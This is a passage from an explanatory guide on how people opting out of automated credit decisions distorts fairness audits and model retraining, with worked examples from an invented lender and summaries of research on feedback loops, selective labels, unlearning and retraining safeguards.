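A lender without an instrument can still use sensitivity analysis. The earlier ranges did this by limiting how much people who leave can differ from those who stay. A lender that knows who had a short file can instead group people by kind of file and vary only the difference that remains within each group between those who leave and those who stay.

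For group B, let k be the odds that the model rejects someone who opts out, divided by the odds that it rejects someone who stays and has the same kind of file. Weighting assumes that k is 1.

| k | False-rejection rate in group B |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 11.4% |
| 1/2 | 12.4% |
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 17.9% |

Group A's rate is 10%. The gap would disappear only if the odds of rejection for people in group B who opt out were less than a sixth of the odds for similar people who stay. An auditor who finds this implausible can conclude that the model treats group B worse, without knowing group B's exact rate. This conclusion is much firmer than the worst-case bounds allowed, and it depends on knowing who had a short file.

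Other versions limit how much a hidden trait can change someone's chance of staying. Liu and colleagues object that analysts choose these limits ad hoc and that the resulting ranges can be too wide to use. The first objection also applies to the table above, so a limit on k needs support from recorded features, like the limits in the invented lender's audit.

### Collecting new data

The lender can rely less on assumptions by collecting data from people who opted out. The simplest design is to ask a random sample of them for permission to run the model on their data for testing only.

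Suppose the lender asks 100 of the 300 people who opted out in group B to let the model score them. Seventy agree, and the model rejects 32 of them. Depending on how many of the other 30 it would have rejected, the rejection rate for all 100 is between 32% and 62%. The model rejects 25% of the people in group B who stay, so its rate for the whole group is between about 26% and 31%, plus a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points at each end. Without the sample, the range would be 21% to 36%.

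Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss the consent problem for medicine. A hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's score, so that the model can later learn from care it did not influence. They compare three ways of choosing the group:

- A random sample of patients, without asking them, represents the population best but overrides their choice.
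- A random sample of whole hospitals or areas treats everyone in one place alike, but the chosen places may be unusual and care then depends on where people live.
- Volunteers have agreed to take part, but probably differ from other patients.

Chislett and colleagues consider random sampling necessary for unbiased data. A lender can't apply this directly to people who opted out, because they refused to be scored without being asked. It could instead randomly choose some branches and have employees decide every case there. Nobody at those branches would need to opt out, so the records would include the kinds of people who opt out elsewhere. But if the lender then tested the model on those records, it would probably be scoring some people who would have objected if given a choice.

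Researchers who use fictitious applicants don't need consent from real ones. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used data from an experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The researchers decided what each CV contained, so no applicant could opt in or out. Younger applicants got a callback 19% of the time, compared with 14% for middle-aged and older applicants with comparable CVs.

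Sariola and colleagues trained hiring models on these callbacks. Equalising callback rates between groups in the training data, a common fix, seemed to make the models fair. But when they corrected the test data for the employers' estimated discrimination, a disparity of roughly 10% appeared. When they also made the data selective, some models that seemed to disadvantage younger applicants actually disadvantaged older ones.

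An employer could run invented CVs through its own model to see whether changing only the applicant's age changes the decision. It can't learn from these CVs whether the decision was correct, because an invented applicant never does the job. It also can't learn what the people who opted out are like, unless it has other information about them to build the CVs from. Invented CVs also raise a consent problem when they are sent to real employers. The employers who received the 40,208 CVs had not agreed to take part, and they spent time on applicants who didn't exist.

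### Choosing a method

| What the organisation has | Method | Main assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of each person who left | Weighting, predicted outcomes or the doubly robust combination | People with the same features have the same rates whether they leave or stay | A few very large weights; weighted results that differ between randomised notices |
| Totals for all applicants | Matching to totals | The same, and no unmatched combination of traits affects leaving | The weighted records don't reproduce a total left out of the matching |
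| Full data on some traits, and averages and variances for the rest | The upper bound of Liu and colleagues | The records of people who stay include every trait that affects leaving | Little overlap with the population; unstable weights; a small sample |
| Randomised notices | Comparison between notices; Heckman's model to cover everyone | The notice affects only who leaves; for Heckman's model, hidden traits follow a bell curve | The notice hardly changes who leaves; a second instrument gives a different answer |
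| Random assignment to employees on the human route | Ranges from each employee's cases | Employees get similar cases | The ranges don't overlap, or the exact formula gives a value outside them |
| No information on hidden reasons for leaving | Sensitivity analysis | The hidden difference is within a stated limit | A recorded feature has a larger effect than the limit allows |
| Permission from a random sample of people who left | Scoring the sample | People who agree resemble those who refuse | Many people refuse, or their known features differ |
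| Only the number of people who left | Worst-case bounds | None about the people who left | The range is too wide to support a decision |

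## Retraining a model after people opt out

Opt-outs can distort the measured performance of an existing model, and they can also change the next one if the lender retrains without the people who opted out. Sometimes the law requires the lender to exclude them, as when people have their data erased or object to its use in training. A lender that builds its training data from a table of scored applications will accidentally exclude everyone who chose human review, even where the law would have let it use their records.

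### When missing records make the next model worse

At the invented lender, applicants with short credit files make up 28.6% of the group B applicants who would repay (400 of 1,400), but only 18.5% of those who remain after opt-outs (220 of 1,190). The harm to the next model depends on why people opted out and how flexible the model is.

If leaving depends only on features that the model uses, such as file length, then people with short files who stay repay as often as those who leave. A model flexible enough to fit each kind of applicant separately still learns the correct link between features and repayment, though less precisely, as long as some people of each kind remain. With 45% fewer records of people with short files, the margin of error on any estimate for this group grows by about 35%.

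A model that is too simple can go wrong even then. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have credit histories of one, five and nine years, and 50%, 80% and 80% of them repay, respectively. The best-fitting straight line predicts a repayment rate of 55% for the one-year applicants. If half of that group opts out for reasons unrelated to repayment, the retrained line fits the other groups more closely and predicts 59% for the one-year applicants. Giving the remaining one-year applicants double weight would bring the prediction back to 55%. A model with a separate estimate for each length of credit history would predict 50% both before and after the opt-outs.

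The link between features and outcomes shifts if, among people with the same features, leaving depends on the outcome. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants with short files would repay. If 450 leave, and only 270 of those would have repaid, then 430 of the remaining 550 repay. The model learns a repayment rate of 78% when the correct figure is 70%. Neither a more flexible model nor weighting by file length can fix this. The error is about 8 points because 45% of these applicants left. In the earlier example of identical files, where 10% left, it was 2 points.

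Experiments suggest that having little data about a group often does little harm by itself. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, then tested the models on data that still contained the group. The tasks included predicting income, reoffending and disease. In six of eight comparisons, removing the whole group did not significantly widen the gap between the two groups' true-positive rates. The largest increase was in a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. Removing all women from its training data widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points.

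Wrong outcomes were worse than missing ones. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 21 points, and relabelling all of them produced a gap of 55. A lender that counted everyone who opted out as a defaulter would be making this kind of error, and would probably do better to leave those records out.

Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random within each group, so those they removed resembled those who stayed. Their results are reassuring about opt-outs that occur at random within a group, but don't cover opt-outs related to repayment.

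### How departures can reinforce themselves

A loss of data that does little harm in one round of retraining could still start a cycle. The model serves some people poorly, more of them leave, the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves them worse.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, analyse this cycle mathematically. In their model, the size of each group changes as follows:

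people next round = people now × share who stay + new arrivals

If the same share of a group leaves each round, its size eventually settles at the number of arrivals per round divided by that share. With 100 arrivals per round in each group, a group that keeps 90% of its members settles at 1,000 people, and one that keeps 80% settles at 500. Retraining can widen this difference. If a model retrained mostly on the larger group's data raised that group's retention to 92% and lowered the other's to 76%, the groups would settle at 1,250 and about 417.

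Zhang and colleagues prove that once the groups' shares start to shift, they keep shifting in the same direction. The main condition is that when a group's share grows, decisions improve for that group and worsen for the other. The proof also assumes that both groups grow at first, in proportion to their arrivals.

The researchers consider two reasons people may leave: the model makes many errors about their group, or approvals in their group don't go to the right people. They measure how well approvals are targeted as the share of the group that is qualified and approved minus the share that is unqualified and approved. The two reasons are closely related because this measure equals the share of qualified people in the group minus the model's error rate. For a group with a fixed share of qualified people, more errors always mean a lower value.

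The researchers then ask which fairness rules keep the groups' shares stable when errors drive departures:

| Rule | What is equal across groups | Keeps shares stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | The score needed for approval | No |
| Statistical parity | The approval rate | No |
| Equal opportunity | One type of error rate, here the false-positive rate | No |
| Equalised loss | The overall error rate | Yes |

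Under the three unsuccessful rules, raising one group's cut-off also raises the other's. The lender therefore has to compromise between the cut-offs that suit each group best, and as one group grows, minimising total errors moves the compromise towards that group's best cut-off. Under equalised loss, both groups have the same error rate and lose the same share of their members, so their sizes stay in proportion to their arrivals. However, a lender can reach equal error rates partly by making more errors about the group it used to serve better.

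A fairness rule works only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. If applicants opt out because they were rejected, rightly or wrongly, equal approval rates might do more to keep them than equal error rates. A lender that doesn't know why people leave can't tell which rule it needs.

Later simulations produce similar cycles. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a platform starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. Users leave if the platform doesn't serve them, and each replacement is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. One group shrinks to 8.9% of users. The remaining users in both groups are also less typical, because only those most interested in the platform's content stay. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same drift from a balanced population to a skewed one.

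One objection is that most people don't apply for loans often enough to react to a model's errors, and someone who is wrongly rejected may never find out. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) partly answers this by assuming that people judge a system by how well it works for others in their group. The system's reputation could then spread without anyone applying twice. The cycle is still more plausible for a credit card company that reviews its customers every few months than for a mortgage lender.

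If a lender's model stops changing from one round of retraining to the next, that is weak evidence that the model is good. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining settled on a model that was 100% accurate for one group and 88% for the other.

All of these studies assume a rule for when people leave. Even the 2019 experiment on real income data simulated departures, because the dataset contained none. The results show that the cycle can happen, but not how often or how fast it does.

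Human review of people who opt out could reduce the loss of training data. A platform learns nothing more about a customer who leaves, but a lender can still see outcomes for people its employees approve. If the model would have rejected most of the people who opt out, the lender loses few outcomes and may gain some, provided that it can legally train on those records and adds them to the training data.

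### Retraining on the people a model approves

People can respond to a model in ways other than opting out. Some applicants pay off a credit card before applying, and a loan can raise or lower a borrower's later credit score. Researchers use the term performative prediction when a deployed model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies how retraining works when this happens and the lender sees repayment only for people it approves.

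In ordinary retraining, the lender deploys a model, observes the resulting population and fits the next model to it:

next model = the model with the lowest average loss on the population that the current model produces

A model is stable if it is already the best fit to the population it produces, so that retraining would not change it. Earlier research showed that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the following quantity is below 1:

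η = ε × β ÷ γ

Here ε limits how much the population shifts when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most η. If η = 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. The result assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to show how badly retraining can go. Each applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θx)) and approves applicants for whom θx is at least 0.

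1. With everyone's outcomes, the best choice is θ = 0. Any higher value would lower the predictions for the 90% with x = −1, who all repay.
2. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only the 10% with x = 1.
3. All of them repay, so retraining on these outcomes favours the highest possible prediction for x = 1. This means choosing θ = B.

The lender's new model ends up as far from the right one as the allowed range permits. If B is 5, it gives people with x = −1 a repayment probability of 0.7%, although all of them would repay. This happens without any performative effect, since the applicants never change.

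In the example, the model is too simple to learn that everyone repays, and one kind of applicant disappears from the data completely. An ordinary credit model has a baseline term, so with full data it could predict a high repayment rate for everyone. The example therefore proves that the worst outcome is possible, but a typical lender should not expect it.

### Training for the worst plausible outcome

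As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data with a range of possible repayment probabilities, from l to u. Let Δ be the loss if the person repays minus the loss if they default. If their true repayment probability is α, their expected loss is:

loss if they default + α × Δ

This changes in a straight line with α, so it is highest at one end of the range. Suppose a rejected applicant has between a 20% and a 60% chance of repaying. If the model predicts 70%, the expected loss is about 0.70 at the upper end of the range and 1.03 at the lower end, so training uses the lower end. If the model predicts 10%, the upper end is worse. The researchers use a smooth version that is easier to minimise and never falls below the expected loss:

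worst-case loss = loss if they default + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

For approved applicants, training uses the ordinary loss and their actual outcomes. If the lender knows nothing about a rejected applicant, so that l = 0 and u = 1, the worst-case loss pulls the prediction for that person towards 50%.

The lender can narrow the range by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. If approved applicants with a score of 60 repay half the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score, applicants with a score of 50 repay between 40% and 60% of the time. The lender has more points of comparison when earlier models approved different people.

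The paper proves a limit on how far this method can stray. Let κ be the largest difference that one round of worst-case retraining can make compared with retraining on everyone's outcomes. For a fixed η below 1, the distance to the stable model eventually stays within:

κ ÷ (1 − η)

If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the limit is 0.2. κ is small when the lender rejects few people or knows their repayment probabilities within narrow ranges. The method may never settle on a single model, but it can't drift beyond the limit.

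The researchers tested it in a simulation based on US credit scores from FICO, a credit-scoring company. In each of 400 rounds, a model assessed 100,000 applicants and approved those it predicted were at least 50% likely to repay. Its predictions then affected their credit scores. Training also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

Worst-case retraining ended closest to the stable model of a lender that saw every outcome. It also nearly matched that lender's loss and disparity between the two groups. Retraining only on approved applicants ended further from that model, and pooling the last three rounds of approved applicants barely helped. A doubly robust method failed, perhaps because such methods need everyone to have some chance of approval.

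Pooling earlier records helps if they include the kinds of people who have since left, but three rounds of approved applicants still include hardly anyone below the cut-off. The failure of pooling can therefore be reconciled with *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), which argues against retraining only on a service's current users and studies models that also learn from earlier rounds. For opt-outs, records from before the right existed are especially valuable because they can include the kinds of people who later left.

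The main simulation also assumed that the lender knew how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants, which it can't learn from approved applicants alone. When the researchers estimated this from 2,000 randomly approved people, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. With that estimate, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001.

In this paper, the model's own threshold determines which outcomes are missing, so applying the paper's approach to opt-outs is an inference. A lender that still has the features of people who leave could also assign them a range of repayment probabilities. The method for narrowing that range is harder to apply, because it relies on outcomes being missing at random, as they are when a fixed cut-off on recorded features determines which are missing. If people also opt out for unrecorded reasons, a range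 based only on people who stay could exclude the true repayment probability for people who leave. The lender would have to widen the range by a stated amount, as in a sensitivity analysis.

### Approving some people below the cut-off

A lender can also collect missing outcomes by approving a few applicants whom the model would reject. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021) show that a lender that never does this will overestimate the typical scores of both repayers and defaulters, because it sees outcomes only for applicants above its cut-off. Approving rejected applicants completely at random corrects the estimates but exposes the lender to very risky loans.

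Their compromise is to experiment only within a band just below the cut-off:

1. The lender estimates a reference point in the scores of people who default, such as the median. Say this is 50, with a cut-off of 60.
2. It sets a lower limit, say 42, so that if the estimate is right, as many defaulters score between 42 and 50 as between 50 and 60.
3. It approves applicants between 42 and 60 with a small probability, and everyone above 60 as usual.
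4. If most of the new defaulters between 42 and 60 score below 50, the estimate was too high, and the lender lowers it. It then sets a new cut-off and a new lower limit.

When the lender updates its estimates, it must also sample the people above the cut-off with the same small probability. Otherwise these people would dominate the data and the overestimate would remain.

Yang and colleagues prove that the method finds the right values if the scores have a single peak and only one feature of their distribution is unknown. In simulations, approving rejected applicants at random corrected the estimates faster and made fewer wrong decisions overall. Random approval did worse when the researchers gave more weight to mistakes about applicants far below the cut-off. The banded method works less well for small groups. In a test on census data with only 1,080 high-income non-white people, the estimate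 for them was still wrong when the data ran out.

Fairness rules also affect how quickly the method corrects its estimates. A rule that lowers a group's cut-off narrows the band below it, so correction takes longer for that group, even though more of its members get loans.

Bounded exploration fills gaps in the repayment data left by rejections. It can't show how people who opted out would repay, because the lender experiments only on people who accept the model's decision. The lender could run a similar experiment on opted-out applicants by randomly approving some of those whom employees narrowly reject. Either way, some borrowers will get loans they can't repay, so the lender should limit the size of the loans as well as their number.

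### When people withhold some of their data

Some people accept the model's decision but withhold an optional feature, such as their bank history. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) examines what models learn from the missing data. In its main example, a health insurer lets customers share data from a fitness app. A standard model can learn that people who don't share tend to cost more and raise their predicted costs, so it infers something about their health from their refusal.

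The researchers compared such models with models that never used the optional feature. The share of non-sharers with a favourable prediction fell from 51% to 33% on the COMPAS reoffending data and from 60% to 45% on a diabetes dataset. In both datasets, the researchers simulated refusals that depended on the feature's value, so the figures don't measure the effect of real refusals.

The less favourable predictions were also more accurate on average, so the objection to them is mainly about consent. Leemann and colleagues propose a rule, Protected User Consent, that lets the model use additional data from people who share it. For anyone who doesn't, the model should predict the average outcome of everyone with the same required features, whether or not they shared.

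One method adds a copy of each sharer's record to the training data, with the optional feature left blank. In one example, three customers live in the same state and have the same plan. Two shared their fitness data and cost $3,000 and $5,000, while one did not share and cost $64,000. A standard model could predict $64,000 for the next person who doesn't share. With the two blank copies added, the model predicts the average of all three, $24,000.

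The rule makes the model somewhat less accurate than a standard one, but the optional data still reduce errors. In a test on the COMPAS data where people shared the optional feature only if it helped them, the error rate was 42.9% without the feature, 40.9% under the rule and 36.7% for a standard model.

A lender could use the same approach when it retrains on a mix of complete and incomplete files. It should also exclude records of past opt-outs from the model's features, or the model may penalise people for having used their right. But the approach depends on having the outcomes of people who withhold data. If the $64,000 customer also refused to let their data be used for training, the model would predict $4,000 for the next person like them. This would keep that person's premium from rising but leave the insurer with a large prediction error.

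### What erasure requests do to accuracy

Machine unlearning is a group of methods for removing a deleted record's influence from a model already trained on it, either by retraining from scratch or by an approximation that takes less computation. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on which people ask to have their data deleted.

In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), deleting a random 20% of the training data and retraining barely changed accuracy on three datasets. On the COMPAS data, for example, accuracy was 65.2% before and 65.4% after.

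Cianfarani and Cohen tested deletion requests chosen to reduce a model's accuracy as much as possible. They trained image classifiers on 25,000 pictures and deleted 9,000 of them, or 36%. Accuracy fell to 83.2% when the deletions were random, and to 81.6% when they began with the pictures that seemed to contribute most to accuracy. When the researchers recalculated each picture's contribution as the deletions went on, accuracy fell to 62.7%. The experiment shows how much harm deletions can do, but a lender's customers are unlikely to come close, because ordinary people couldn't coordinate like this without knowing the whole dataset.

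Their theoretical example is more relevant to lending. In it, a model stores the correct answer for each kind of person in its training data and guesses for any other kind. Deletions do no harm until the last record of a kind is removed, when the model's error on that kind jumps to 50%. Real models generalise from similar people, so their error should rise less abruptly. Still, the lender should track how many records remain for each kind of applicant, because the total can stay high even when a small kind has no records left.

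The unlearning method also affects fairness. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) examined deletions that came mostly from one group. One method, SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Results were generally fairer when the researchers split the data by which group was likely to request deletion. A lender could do this only if it knew in advance which group that was, and the pattern can change quickly, as it did in the NHS figures.

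Such damage would barely change the overall false-rejection rate, as in the hypothetical lender's audit. If the false-rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points among the 400 people in group B who have short files and would repay, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

### A procedure for retraining

A lender can detect many of these problems if it prepares before the opt-out begins.

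The lender sets aside a random reference sample of past applicants, with their features, group membership and outcomes, and never trains on it. A sample from before the opt-out includes the kinds of people who will later leave. Because the lender sees outcomes only for applicants it approves (the selective labels problem), the sample should include some applicants from below the cut-off who were approved at random. If people in the sample later opt out or have their data erased, the lender may have to remove them, and it should record how many people of each kind it removes.

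The lender needs to count opt-outs by group and kind of file. It should also log the model version for each opt-out, so that it can look for a feedback cycle. If opt-outs among people with short files rise after each version that rejects more of them, poor service may be driving them away. The lender should log the dates of new notices and relevant news too, to check whether they explain the rise instead.

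**The lender trains the next model with and without a correction.** One version uses the unaltered records of people who have not opted out, and the other applies weights or one of the methods above. The lender then compares both with the current model on the reference sample, separately for each group and kind of file.

| Result on the reference sample | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
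| Both new models do as well as the current one | Opt-outs have done little damage so far | Deploy the simpler one and keep logging |
| Only the corrected model does as well | The uncorrected model is too simple for the new mix of applicants | Use the correction or a more flexible model |
| Both do worse, mainly for kinds of applicant who often opt out | People who leave may differ from similar people who stay | Collect outcomes from people who left before deploying |
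| Both do worse for everyone | Repayment has probably changed since the sample | Refresh the sample and repeat the comparison |

The explanations in the last two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a recession might affect people with short files most. Outcomes from the human route can help separate these explanations.

Comparing two models on the same people measures the change in the false-rejection rate more precisely than the margin of error on one model's rate suggests. With 400 people with short files who would repay, a false-rejection rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Suppose the old and new models disagree about only 40 of these people, with the new one rejecting 28 whom the old one approved and approving 12 whom the old one rejected. The rate has then risen by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.

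**Decide in advance when to stop and investigate.** Otherwise the people who built the new model will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The right limits depend on how costly errors are, but a lender might pause deployment if:

- more than 30% of any kind of applicant opts out,
- fewer than 200 training records remain for any kind of applicant that the lender regularly decides about, or
- the false-rejection rate of any group or kind of file rises by more than 3 points on the reference sample, and by more than chance would explain.

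The hypothetical lender would already have to pause, because 45% of the people in group B who have short credit files and would repay their loans opt out. During the investigation, the lender could keep using its current model if it still performs acceptably on recent applicants, and have employees review borderline cases with short files.
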